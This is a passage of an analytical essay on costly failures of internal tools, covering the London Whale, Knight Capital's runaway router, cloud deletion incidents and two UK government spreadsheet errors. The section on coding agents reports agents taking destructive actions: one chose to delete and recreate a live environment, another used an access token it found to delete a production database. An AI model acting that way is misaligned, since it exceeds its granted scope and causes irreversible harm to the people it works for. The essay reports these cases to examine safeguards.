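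The formula error accounts for an even smaller share. Without it, the CIO would still have been using a model it had wanted partly because it produced lower risk figures. A corrected version might still have brought the CIO under its limit, or it might have produced about the same figure as the old model.

### Whether weak scrutiny was the reason

Metrick (2019), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale D*, reports the task force's finding that the CIO got less attention from senior managers than the parts of JPMorgan that dealt with clients. He notes that the CIO managed $350 billion, almost double the shareholders' equity in the entire bank. A few months after the loss, JPMorgan Chase conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors, that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio. One internal email describes the investment bank's controls for credit risk and adds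 that "we (obviously) need to implement this in CIO as soon as possible".

This only partly fits the idea that organisations neglect their internal tools. The investment bank's risk models were also internal tools that customers never saw. Unlike the investment bank, the CIO had no clients at all. It had also made money every year until 2012, which gave managers little reason to ask questions. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, quotes the task force's view that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

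Reviewers who had not built the spreadsheets examined the model and correctly described what was wrong with the process, but let the CIO use the model anyway. If they had refused approval until the CIO automated the calculation and tested it against hand-worked examples, that work would very likely have exposed the formula error, provided the error was already there in January. But anyone working in the spreadsheets could have introduced it later, in which case only repeated checks would have caught it.

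Outside supervision did not make up for this. In May, OCC staff were circulating comments from January that had forecast the 44% fall in the CIO's VaR, so the regulator may well have had the information since then. In mid-April, about a week after the press first reported on the trades, an OCC email described the "Whale Trade issue" as "closed".

The warning came instead from hedge funds and rival banks, which were on the other side of Iksil's trades and could see how large they were. They told reporters at Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*, who published the first stories on 6 April. By then Drew had stopped the trading, and the outsiders could not have known about the spreadsheet.

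## The software update that cost Knight Capital $460 million

JPMorgan's spreadsheet could do damage only through the people who relied on its figures, but Knight Capital, a New Jersey trading firm, had a program that bought and sold shares without anyone approving each trade. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in a software update made the program repeat customers' orders millions of times in about 45 minutes. Knight lost about $460 million and needed rescuing within days.

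Most of the details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against Knight by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### What the router did

Knight was a market maker, meaning it offered to buy and sell shares at prices it quoted and made money from the difference between its buying and selling prices. It also handled orders from retail brokers and accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

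A customer who wants to buy 1,000 shares may not be able to get them all at a good price on one exchange, so an order router splits up the order, perhaps sending an order for 400 shares to one exchange and 600 to another. Knight's router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and sent "child" orders to the market. A router also needs a count of the shares bought so far, so that it stops sending child orders once the parent order is filled.

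SMARS was an internal-use tool because Knight ran it and did not supply it to anyone. Its orders reached a public market, but customers saw only whether Knight had filled their own orders. On 1 August, the surplus trades went into one of Knight's accounts, and Knight Capital (2012) announced the next day that the trades had not harmed its clients. If that is right, customers had no reason to complain while the fault was running. But some other traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise.

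### How an unused function came back

In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its live servers. In 2005, engineers moved the part that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the router's code, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change, presumably because it was no longer in use.

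In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that determined which function SMARS ran. Setting the flag to "yes" would run the new function on servers with the new code but Power Peg on any server with the old code, so reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code.

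Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read them.

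### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for purchases and sales it had already completed. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

- The fault affected 212 customer orders, all of them small.
- SMARS made over 4 million trades trying to fill them, or about 19,000 for each customer order.
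- The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks.
- Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router from exceeding it. Knight's monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several systems, so staff could not quickly tell which system these trades came from.

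Knight's engineers searched for the problem while SMARS was still trading. The new code was an obvious possible cause, and at one point they removed it from the seven servers that had it. This brought Power Peg back on those servers too, so new orders arriving at any of the eight could now trigger the fault.

Knight first put its trading loss at $440 million, then raised it to $457.6 million in its third-quarter results, or $461.1 million with related costs (Knight Capital, 2012). The firm had earned $187 million before tax in all of 2011, according to Knight Capital's *Form 10-K*, and it lost about two and a half times that amount in 45 minutes of trading. Its share price fell by about three-quarters in two days. A group of investors put in $400 million and received about 73% of the firm, according to A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle*.

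### Likelihood, duration and speed

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10 million a minute, the figure with which Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, opened the *New York Times* report. It is only an average. Knight's own buying had pushed up many share prices, and Popper writes that the losses seem to have come when it sold the shares back for less. Still, the average is useful for separating three things that determine how much a fault can be expected to cost:

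Expected loss = likelihood that the fault starts doing damage × how long it runs × damage per minute

Runaway trading programs were fairly common. For *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people in the industry. Every exchange in the study and two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one runaway program. One firm had two, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first. Knight itself had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks left test data in a live trading system.

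Few of these incidents can have cost close to $460 million, so the likelihood of an incident does not explain the size of Knight's loss. Duration doesn't either, because Knight's fault went uncorrected for only 45 minutes, while JPMorgan used its faulty spreadsheet for months. The defect in Power Peg was seven years old by 2012, but it cost nothing until an order triggered it. Its age mattered because it gave people time to forget what the old code did.

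The loss was so large because it accumulated so quickly. A spreadsheet error that costs $10,000 a day would take 126 years to lose $460 million. At $10 million a minute, a team that found and stopped the fault in five minutes would still have lost around $50 million. Human reviewers can make such a fault less likely, but once it starts, only an automatic control is fast enough to keep the loss small. The same is true of some maintenance scripts at cloud companies.

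Speed was also the easiest of the three to estimate in advance. Anyone could have asked how much a router that handled about 1% of US share trading might lose if it didn't stop, without having to foresee the combination of an old function, a reused flag and a missed server that caused the accident. Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, likewise said that brokers should ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions" (SEC, 2013).

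### A check for each stage

The accident needed every one of these mistakes, so preventing any of them would have avoided most or all of the loss.

| Stage | Check that would have stopped the loss | What it would have reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Knight retires Power Peg (2003) | Confirm that the code is gone from live servers | Likelihood |
| Engineers move the share counter (2005) | Retest Power Peg with a single order | Likelihood |
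| Engineers reuse the flag (2012) | Search for old code that still responds to it | Likelihood |
| Technician installs the new code (late July) | Compare the code on all eight servers | Likelihood |
| Emails arrive (from 8:01) | Have someone read them and hold back the router | Likelihood |
| Unwanted trades begin (9:30) | Stop the router automatically at the account's limit | Duration |
| Engineers attempt a repair | Disconnect the router first | Duration |

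Comparing the servers was probably the best check available before the market opened. It takes minutes, a script can do it, and it would have worked even if nobody at Knight remembered Power Peg. The emails were a weaker check because someone would have had to notice, understand and act on them within an hour and a half.

The automatic stop would have helped even more, because it works without anyone knowing what the fault is. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a stop at the $2 million limit would have taken effect almost immediately. Even with a $100 million limit, the router would have reached it in about 40 seconds. Knight's final loss was about 7% of the value of the positions, which suggests that stopping at $100 million would have limited the loss to roughly $7 million.

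None of these controls reduces speed, but a cap on the number of orders per minute would. The Chicago Fed researchers list such a cap among the controls that might have contained Knight's loss. But it would have to be high enough to allow normal trading on a busy day, and checks take time. Most of the firms the researchers interviewed that built their own trading systems applied fewer checks to some strategies so that orders would reach the exchange sooner.

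In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, objects to this way of analysing accidents. He argues that pointing to what people failed to do doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time, and that the decisive moments are obvious only to someone who knows the outcome. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with SEC rules, so its order leaves out much of what an engineer would want to know, such as who received the emails and how many other messages they were getting. Allspaw also points out that going back to the last working version is a normal response when an update goes wrong.

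He is right about the emails and the rollback. The objection is much weaker against the automatic stop, because the SEC already required brokers to have one when the accident happened. Knight also knew how to build one, because one of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Disconnecting the router by hand would have been harder than the table suggests, because it meant halting real customers' orders over a problem nobody yet understood. Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. Commentators had criticised Knight for not stopping, and some criticised the exchange for stopping unnecessarily. An engineer who expects blame either way will probably want to be sure before acting, and at $10 million a minute that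 delay is expensive. Deciding in advance when to disconnect and who may do it would help, but the SEC found that Knight had no such guidance.

### The market access rule

The rule that Knight broke is Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced it for firms that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. It covers trades that a firm makes with its own money as well as those it makes for customers. Firms have to:

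- block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- block orders that appear to be mistakes, because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders
- keep a written description of these controls
- review the controls at least once a year and have the chief executive certify that they comply.

The rule began to apply in July 2011, a year before the accident. By then, Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them good enough. According to the SEC, the department mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later reviews also omitted this question, and they were not very independent because a senior member of the relevant business unit had to approve each one.

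Knight had controls against mistaken orders in its customer interface and in two other systems that handled orders before they reached SMARS, but very few after that point. It did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have revealed thousands of trades for each customer order. Knight was much better protected against its customers' mistakes than against its own, as we would expect if firms under-govern their internal tools. The neglect was uneven, though, since other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code.

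Knight could have found the gap after the $7.5 million loss in 2011. It restricted the system involved to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of test data to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certification, which because of a drafting error stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees, all of whom believed the firm was following the rule, had signed similar statements.

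The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had lost in the accident. Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident, so the threat of a larger fine might not have helped much unless it led someone to examine the router. An outside reviewer looking for missing controls, as the consultant later had to do, would have had a better chance of finding the problem than a manager signing a certificate.

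The market access rule still applies, and the latest oversight report from FINRA (2025), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has a section on it. In 2023, the SEC proposed to go further by extending its rule on exchanges' computer systems to large brokers. The change would have required those brokers to keep a written inventory of the systems covered by the rule. The SEC (2025) withdrew that proposal and 13 others in June 2025.

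## Maintenance scripts and AI coding agents at cloud companies

Knight's router traded on its own, but most maintenance tools at cloud companies act only when an engineer gives them a command. Usually an experienced engineer is running a routine command. In three well-documented cases, one wrong or missing value in a routine job caused an outage for outside customers.

| | Amazon S3, 2017 | Atlassian, 2022 | Google Cloud and UniSuper, 2024 |
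|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Remove a few servers | Delete an old app from customers' sites | Set up a private cloud |
| Mistake | Mistyped input | Identifiers of whole sites, not of the app | Blank field |
| Missing check | Minimum number of servers | Confirmation of what the script would delete | Notice before deletion |
| Customers affected | No count from Amazon | 775 | One, with 647,000 members |
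| Time to recover | Just over 4 hours | Up to 14 days | About two weeks |
| Loss estimate | $150 million for S&P 500 companies | None from Atlassian | None from Google |

### Amazon's mistyped command

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stores other companies' files in a service called S3. On the morning of 28 February 2017, its engineers were investigating why S3's billing system was slow. One of them followed a written procedure to remove a few servers but entered one input incorrectly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the command removed more servers than intended, including some that supported the index of every file's location in the region. Without the index, S3 could not retrieve any files, although the files were intact.

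AWS had designed S3 to cope with losing a lot of servers, but this time two of its systems needed a full restart. Engineers had not fully restarted either system in the larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown a great deal since then, so the restart took longer than they expected. Customers could begin reading files again after just under three hours and storing new ones after a little over four. For the first two hours, AWS could not properly update its status page because the page's control panel depended on S3.

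Axios (2017) reported that Cyence, a startup that estimated the cost of cyber risks, put the losses at $150 million for companies in the S&P 500 and $160 million for US financial firms. The two groups overlap, so adding the figures would double-count some losses. Both figures are also rough, since Cyence produced them within days and some of the lost sales were probably only postponed. WGBH (2017) cites a more direct measurement by Apica, a website-monitoring company, which found that the websites of 54 of the top 100 online retailers had slowed by at least 20%. Quartz saw no indication that Amazon would have to cover its customers' losses.

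AWS did not say who, if anyone, had reviewed the tool. But after the outage it began auditing its other operational tools for similar safety checks, which suggests that nobody had done this systematically before. A reviewer could have found the problem by asking how many servers one command could remove, without foreseeing the typo.

### Atlassian's list of identifiers

Atlassian sells Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. By 2022, it had built a formerly separate app into one of its products and wanted to delete the old copies. The team that requested the deletion gave the team that ran it identifiers for customers' entire sites instead of identifiers for the old app on those sites. The deletion command accepted both kinds of identifier and gave no warning about which it would delete. On 5 April, a script using this command deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes.

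Atlassian had not skipped its usual checks. The script passed all three of the ones that Atlassian (2022) describes in its review of the incident:

- Colleagues reviewed the script, but they looked at which command it used and how, not at the identifiers.
- Engineers ran it in a test environment, where the customers' identifiers did not exist.
- They ran it on 30 real sites, and it worked, because the identifiers for those sites dated from before the misunderstanding.

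These checks were all reasonable tests of the code, which worked as intended, but nobody tested the new list. Looking up a handful of the 883 identifiers would very likely have caught the mistake.

Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard process. A customer complained after eight minutes, while the script was still running, but Atlassian took another 67 minutes to confirm that the script was responsible. The script had also deleted contact details and site addresses, so Atlassian did not have a complete list of people to call, and most of the affected customers could not use the normal support form, which required a valid site address.

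Atlassian had backups, and it says no customer lost more than five minutes of data. Recovery was slow because the company had to restore hundreds of sites at once and had only prepared to restore a few. Its first method had about 70 steps and would have taken three weeks. Engineers then developed a faster one that reused the old site identifiers. For the last customers, the outage lasted up to 14 days, almost 900 times as long as the script had run. Stopping the router sooner would have prevented most of Knight's losses, but the harm from a deletion depends mainly on how quickly the owner can recover the data.

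### A setting that outlived its tool

Google's operators departed from their usual process and used the internal tool because UniSuper needed capacity in a particular place. They left a field blank, which led to the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud. Google Cloud retired the tool in late 2023 and automated its work, but the end date the tool had created stayed in the system until the private cloud was deleted the following spring. Knight's retired trading function had similarly stayed on its servers. Google searched its other private clouds for the same problem only after the deletion. If it had searched when it retired the tool, it would probably have found UniSuper's end date months before it took effect.

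Google says the incident affected one customer, UniSuper, a fund that managed $135 billion for 647,000 members, according to Slashdot's *Google Cloud Explains How It Accidentally Deleted a Customer Account*, which quotes an Ars Technica report of a two-week outage. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reported that the fund expected to restore the first online services for members after a week offline. TechSpot says service was fully restored on 15 May.

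UniSuper lost both its primary and secondary systems, according to iTnews. A second copy in another data centre helps if the first data centre catches fire, but a valid deletion command can remove both copies. UniSuper recovered because it also had separate backups, including some that used another company's software.

Google had another failure without warning on 19 May 2026, when an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended many accounts, including that of Railway, a company that runs other companies' applications. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google did not contact customers beforehand. Railway regained access to its account within about 20 minutes of its first alert, but needed roughly eight hours to get everything running again. It accepted responsibility for relying so heavily on one supplier. Google had not publicly explained the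 suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it, so it is unclear whether an operator's mistake, a faulty rule or something else caused it.

### Why operators' commands reach so far

To do maintenance, engineers need powerful permissions, such as the ability to stop services and delete data. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk about how Google protects its live systems, gives the example of an engineer who wants to shut down a service in a group of servers that no customers are using. A typo in the group's name, or a command typed into the wrong window, shuts down a live service instead.

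Maintenance commands also act on many machines at once, because nobody can look after thousands of servers one at a time. An engineer might write a quick script to delete old files from a few servers, and select those servers with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any name. If the wildcard is in the wrong place, the script will delete files from every server.

Companies also trust the people who use these tools. Designers of customer features expect users to make mistakes, so they add confirmations, but designers of tools for colleagues tend to assume that the colleagues know what they are doing. That assumption is reasonable for any one engineer but much less so for a large workforce. Czapiński and Wolafka suppose that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. For a team of 14, the chance of at least one such outage is 1 − 0.999^14, or about 1.4%.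 A company with 100 services might have 1,400 engineers with this kind of access, which raises the chance to 75%.

### How many outages start with a change

Changes to software and configuration trigger most outages at Google. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of internal reports from 2010 to 2017, found that new software versions triggered 37% of outages and new configurations 31%, compared with 2% for hardware. *Evolve or Die*, a 2016 paper on more than 100 serious failures in Google's network, found that many happened during a management operation (quoted in *Incidents*, an analysis of outage trends).

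Configuration errors also seem to spread further than other faults. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) used a language model to classify failure reports that Microsoft and Google published about their clouds in 2020. Configuration errors were the most common cause overall, and they led by a wide margin among outages that hit several regions. Outages confined to one region had a more even mix of causes, including heavy load and failing machines.

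Google's 68% includes ordinary product releases in which the operator and the release tool may have worked perfectly but the new version had a bug, so it doesn't show that maintenance tools cause two-thirds of outages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) has a category closer to Amazon's typo. It attributes 24.5% of the incidents it covers to configuration problems, including 13.1% to operators' own configuration mistakes. Czapiński and Wolafka estimate that stricter controls on live systems could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered in scope. The two percentages measure different things and their closeness is a coincidence, but both suggest that operators' slips cause a noticeable minority of outages.

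None of these sources reports how many changes went well. Hardware may account for so few outages because engineers have spent decades building systems that keep running when a machine breaks, and it is harder to protect a system from an authorised instruction to delete it.

### Coding agents with an engineer's permissions

Technology companies have started giving some of this maintenance work to AI agents. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system customers use to view their cloud costs. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* (2026) cites four people familiar with the matter as saying that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, so the internal tool here was Amazon's own setup, which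 employees said gave AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", because someone had misconfigured the permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

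The two accounts are compatible. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. It is unclear whether an engineer with the same permissions would have done the same, and Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. It is clearer that a check was missing. The newspaper reported that engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes but did not get it in this case. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The incident is therefore fairly good evidence of weak scrutiny, but the loss was not outsized.

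The *Financial Times* also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon told the newspaper that the disruption had not affected any AWS service that customers use, and later called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false".

A dispute over Amazon's shopping site is harder to settle. The site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal document, prepared for a meeting, that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. A senior vice president had also written that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

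Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI. An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. A document written for colleagues is usually better evidence than a press statement, but this one was a draft, and the deletion may have corrected an error. The incidents show at most that AI advice contributed to one outage.

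The PocketOS case is better documented because the company that hosted its data published a technical account. PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, and three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding program Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane.

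PocketOS's host was Railway, whose account Google suspended a month later. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, so the agent could use it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway later recovered all the data.

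People could make the same mistake without an agent. On 13 April, before Crane's complaint became public, another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked for help in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum. In a related thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee confirmed that the command had no grace period and pointed out that this was documented. Railway added the 48-hour delay only after the PocketOS case attracted wide attention.

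This complicates the idea that products get more scrutiny than internal tools, because the deletion command was part of a product and at least one customer had already reported being hurt by it. Publicity seems to have mattered instead, and an agent's mistake attracts it more easily than a person's. Abdelwahab still thinks agents are riskier users of such commands, because they act faster, may not distinguish a test system from a live one, and tend to keep going after a mistake.

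### Limits on what a command can do

After the S3 outage, AWS changed its tool to block any command that would take a system below its minimum capacity. If an index needs 80 of its 100 servers, for example, an engineer can remove 20 but not 21. Because the check depends only on how many servers would be left, it works against typos, misunderstandings and badly judged commands from AI agents. But somebody has to work out the minimum and update it as the system grows.

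AWS also made the tool remove servers more slowly. A rate limit like this gives people time to notice a problem. Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute. At one site a minute, it would have deleted 75 by the time staff traced the first complaint to it, if that complaint had come just as early. Atlassian's related fix is to try new kinds of deletion on its own sites first, then on customers' sites in stages. Its 30-site trial shows that the stages have to use the same list as the full run.

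Delayed deletion, or "soft delete", makes data unavailable but keeps it for a set period before erasing it. Customers notice at once that something is missing, and the company can restore it without rebuilding from backups. This would probably have been the most useful protection for Atlassian, UniSuper and PocketOS. But it has to cover every route to deletion. Google and Railway already gave customers a warning or a grace period on the usual route, and both deletions bypassed it. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had also reduced the number of its services that could delete anything.

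How much a second person's approval helps depends on what that person sees. Atlassian's reviewers saw correct code, but almost anyone would have stopped the script if it had displayed "delete 883 entire customer sites" and asked for confirmation. Google's system for sensitive operations comes closer to this. An engineer sends the command to an intermediary program, which holds the permissions and runs the command only after a colleague has reviewed the request. The same arrangement could work for AI agents, but they issue so many commands that a reviewer may start approving them without reading them. It would make sense to require approval only for commands that are hard to undo, and to give agents narrow permissions for everything else. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab admits that its setup process made the broadest tokens the easiest to choose.

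These limits can get in the way during an emergency, when an engineer may need to shut down half a system immediately or the approval program may be down. Google therefore keeps a "break-glass" route, which bypasses the normal checks but leaves a record. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend counting how often people use it outside emergencies.

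## Two British government spreadsheets that harmed outsiders

The companies that rented servers from Amazon or Google had chosen their supplier, and UniSuper had kept separate backups. The people put at risk by two British government spreadsheets had made no such choice. In autumn 2020, one spreadsheet caused contact tracers to miss thousands of people with Covid-19. In 2022, an official emailed the other outside the government without realising that it contained the details of thousands of Afghans who feared the Taliban. Both problems involved stored records, not formulas, so the government's existing rules for reviewing models might not have caught them.

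### The missing Covid-19 cases

Public Health England (PHE), the agency that tracked infections, passed positive test results to contact tracers, who asked each infected person for their recent contacts and told those contacts to stay at home. An automated process collected the results in Excel files, using an older format that held only 65,536 rows, one-sixteenth as many as the current format. When a file was full, the process left out the remaining cases.

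PHE discovered the problem overnight on Friday 2 October 2020. By then, 15,841 cases had gone missing over eight days, so the published daily counts were too low by about 2,000 on average. PHE sent the missing cases to contact tracers by 1 a.m. on 3 October and split the files into smaller ones, according to the Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*.

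The tracers then had a backlog. By Monday afternoon, they had not yet asked roughly half of the infected people for their contacts, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. Experts recommended finding contacts within 48 hours. By 12 October, the tracers had reached 79% of the infected people, according to an official letter published by UK Parliament (2020). Three-quarters of the cases dated from the last three days of the fault, so most of the delays were fairly short.

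People who tested positive still received their own results on time. Their contacts did not know they should stay at home, so the error mainly endangered the people those contacts went on to meet. None of them could have noticed the fault, because they did not know they had been exposed and were not expecting a call.

The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told MPs that the process relied on a "legacy system" and that the decision to replace it was made in July, Digital Health reported. PHE could have caught the fault on the first day without a new system, by automatically comparing the number of positive results it received with the number it passed on.

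### How many people the error harmed

Some areas of England had far more delayed cases than others, apparently by chance. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, the economists Fetzer and Graeber used this as a natural experiment. They compared otherwise similar areas and found that infections and deaths rose faster where more cases had been delayed. They estimated that the error led to more than 125,000 extra infections (about eight for each delayed case) and 1,500 extra deaths.

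That ratio is possible because one infection can start a long chain. Suppose each infected person infects 1.2 others, and each round of infection takes five days. One extra infection then leads to a total of about 20 over six weeks, so about 6,000 extra infections at the start would lead to 125,000.

Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes*, looked for those early infections in individual people's records. They compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 other cases from the same days, then followed their contacts and their contacts' contacts. Tracing typically took six days for the delayed cases and three for the others.

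| | Fetzer and Graeber | Findlater and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Areas with more and fewer delayed cases | Delayed cases and other cases |
| Data | Public statistics for each area | Tracing, hospital and death records |
| Extra infections | Over 125,000 | No overall increase, but some outside households |
| Extra deaths | Over 1,500 | No detectable increase |
| Main weakness | Areas may have differed in other ways | Misses contacts whom nobody reported |

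The delay was most likely to harm the contacts' own contacts. Among those who lived in a different household from the person who exposed them, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other group. The difference among direct contacts was smaller. Multiplying the two differences by the number of people involved gives only about 90 extra infections. Ten of the 34,047 direct contacts in the delayed group died within 28 days of a positive test, a slightly lower rate than in the other group.

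Findlater and colleagues suggest that the earlier estimate may be too high because the epidemic was already growing faster in some regions. That estimate also counted cases by test dates from 20 to 27 September, which do not closely match the results that went missing. Their own study could have missed infections among strangers, and a small difference in deaths would have been hard to detect. If the backlog slowed tracing for everyone, including the comparison group, the study would understate the harm. Several of the researchers worked for the agency that replaced PHE.

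The published version of *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021) still concluded that timely tracing had prevented many infections and deaths. But a 2025 review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, classed the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive. The only natural experiment it included concerned this same failure and did not suggest a benefit. Records of individual people seem more convincing because they follow the chains of infection through which a delay would do harm. The true number of deaths was probably far below 1,500 but may not have been zero.

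### The rows an official could not see

After the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, many Afghans who had worked with British forces applied to move to Britain. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) sometimes had to ask outsiders to confirm applicants' identities. On 22 February 2022, an official emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact for this purpose. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, the ministry later told MPs that the official had expected the spreadsheet to cover about 150 people.

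The file actually had 33,345 lines of data about roughly 18,700 applicants, including names, contact details and some information about relatives, according to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025). Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak* reports that the extra data was in hidden rows. Hiding a row in Excel leaves its data in the file, and anyone who receives the file can display the row again.

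The MoD found out almost 18 months later, on 14 August 2023, after someone posted details of ten applicants on Facebook. A woman who helps Afghans with their applications was one of the first people to raise the alarm. She said caseworkers in Pakistan told her there was "no cause for concern", according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a summary of a report by Parliament's Defence Committee. PHE, by contrast, had discovered its own error within about a week.

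The ministry had been warned before the leak. Since June 2021, government guidance had told staff to check spreadsheets for hidden rows, columns and tabs before sharing them. In September 2021, the same resettlement scheme had exposed the email addresses of 245 applicants. At the time of the leak, the ministry was still managing cases with improvised spreadsheets on shared sites. It introduced a purpose-built system three months later, in May 2022.

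The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026) called the leak "not simply an individual mistake, but a foreseeable systemic failure", as quoted in EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach*. The MPs blamed unsuitable tools, weak procedures and poor training, and said the pressure after the fall of Kabul did not excuse letting these problems continue into 2022. Another committee found that the ministry knew its systems were inadequate when it set up the scheme, according to EIN's *Public Accounts Committee criticises MoD for “farrago of errors”*.

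The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was less critical. It thought the ministry did have policies designed to address such risks, and that some risk was unavoidable when staff had to check identities urgently. But the commissioner told MPs that spreadsheets were not suited to 30,000 lines of data, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Weak scrutiny is a convincing explanation here because the missing check was simple and already required. A colleague who looked for hidden rows would very likely have found them.

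### What the leak cost

The government feared that the Taliban would use the file to find people who had helped Britain. In April 2024, it began inviting those it thought were at greatest risk to move to Britain, if they did not qualify for another resettlement scheme. In 2025, the MoD estimated that this new scheme, then secret, would cost about £850 million for 7,355 people, including relatives.

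The auditors did not receive enough evidence to be confident in that estimate. The ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately, and said this was to comply with a court order that kept the scheme secret. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026) reports that the expected number of people has fallen to 4,926, mainly because many of the others turned out to qualify for the main scheme. At the ministry's average of £128,000 per person, 4,926 people would cost about £630 million, but this is a rough figure because the average excludes costs from before 2023–24.

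The same report puts the cost of all Afghan resettlement at £5.7 billion from 2021–22 to 2032–33, of which the government had spent £3.1 billion by December 2025. Only about a tenth of the people covered by the £5.7 billion came through the secret scheme, so the leak accounts for only part of the cost.

Compensation could add to the cost. The law firm Leigh Day says it represents more than 250 affected Afghans. The ministry agreed to pay up to £4,000 each to 277 people affected by the September 2021 leak. Paying £4,000 to every applicant in the 2022 file would cost about £75 million.

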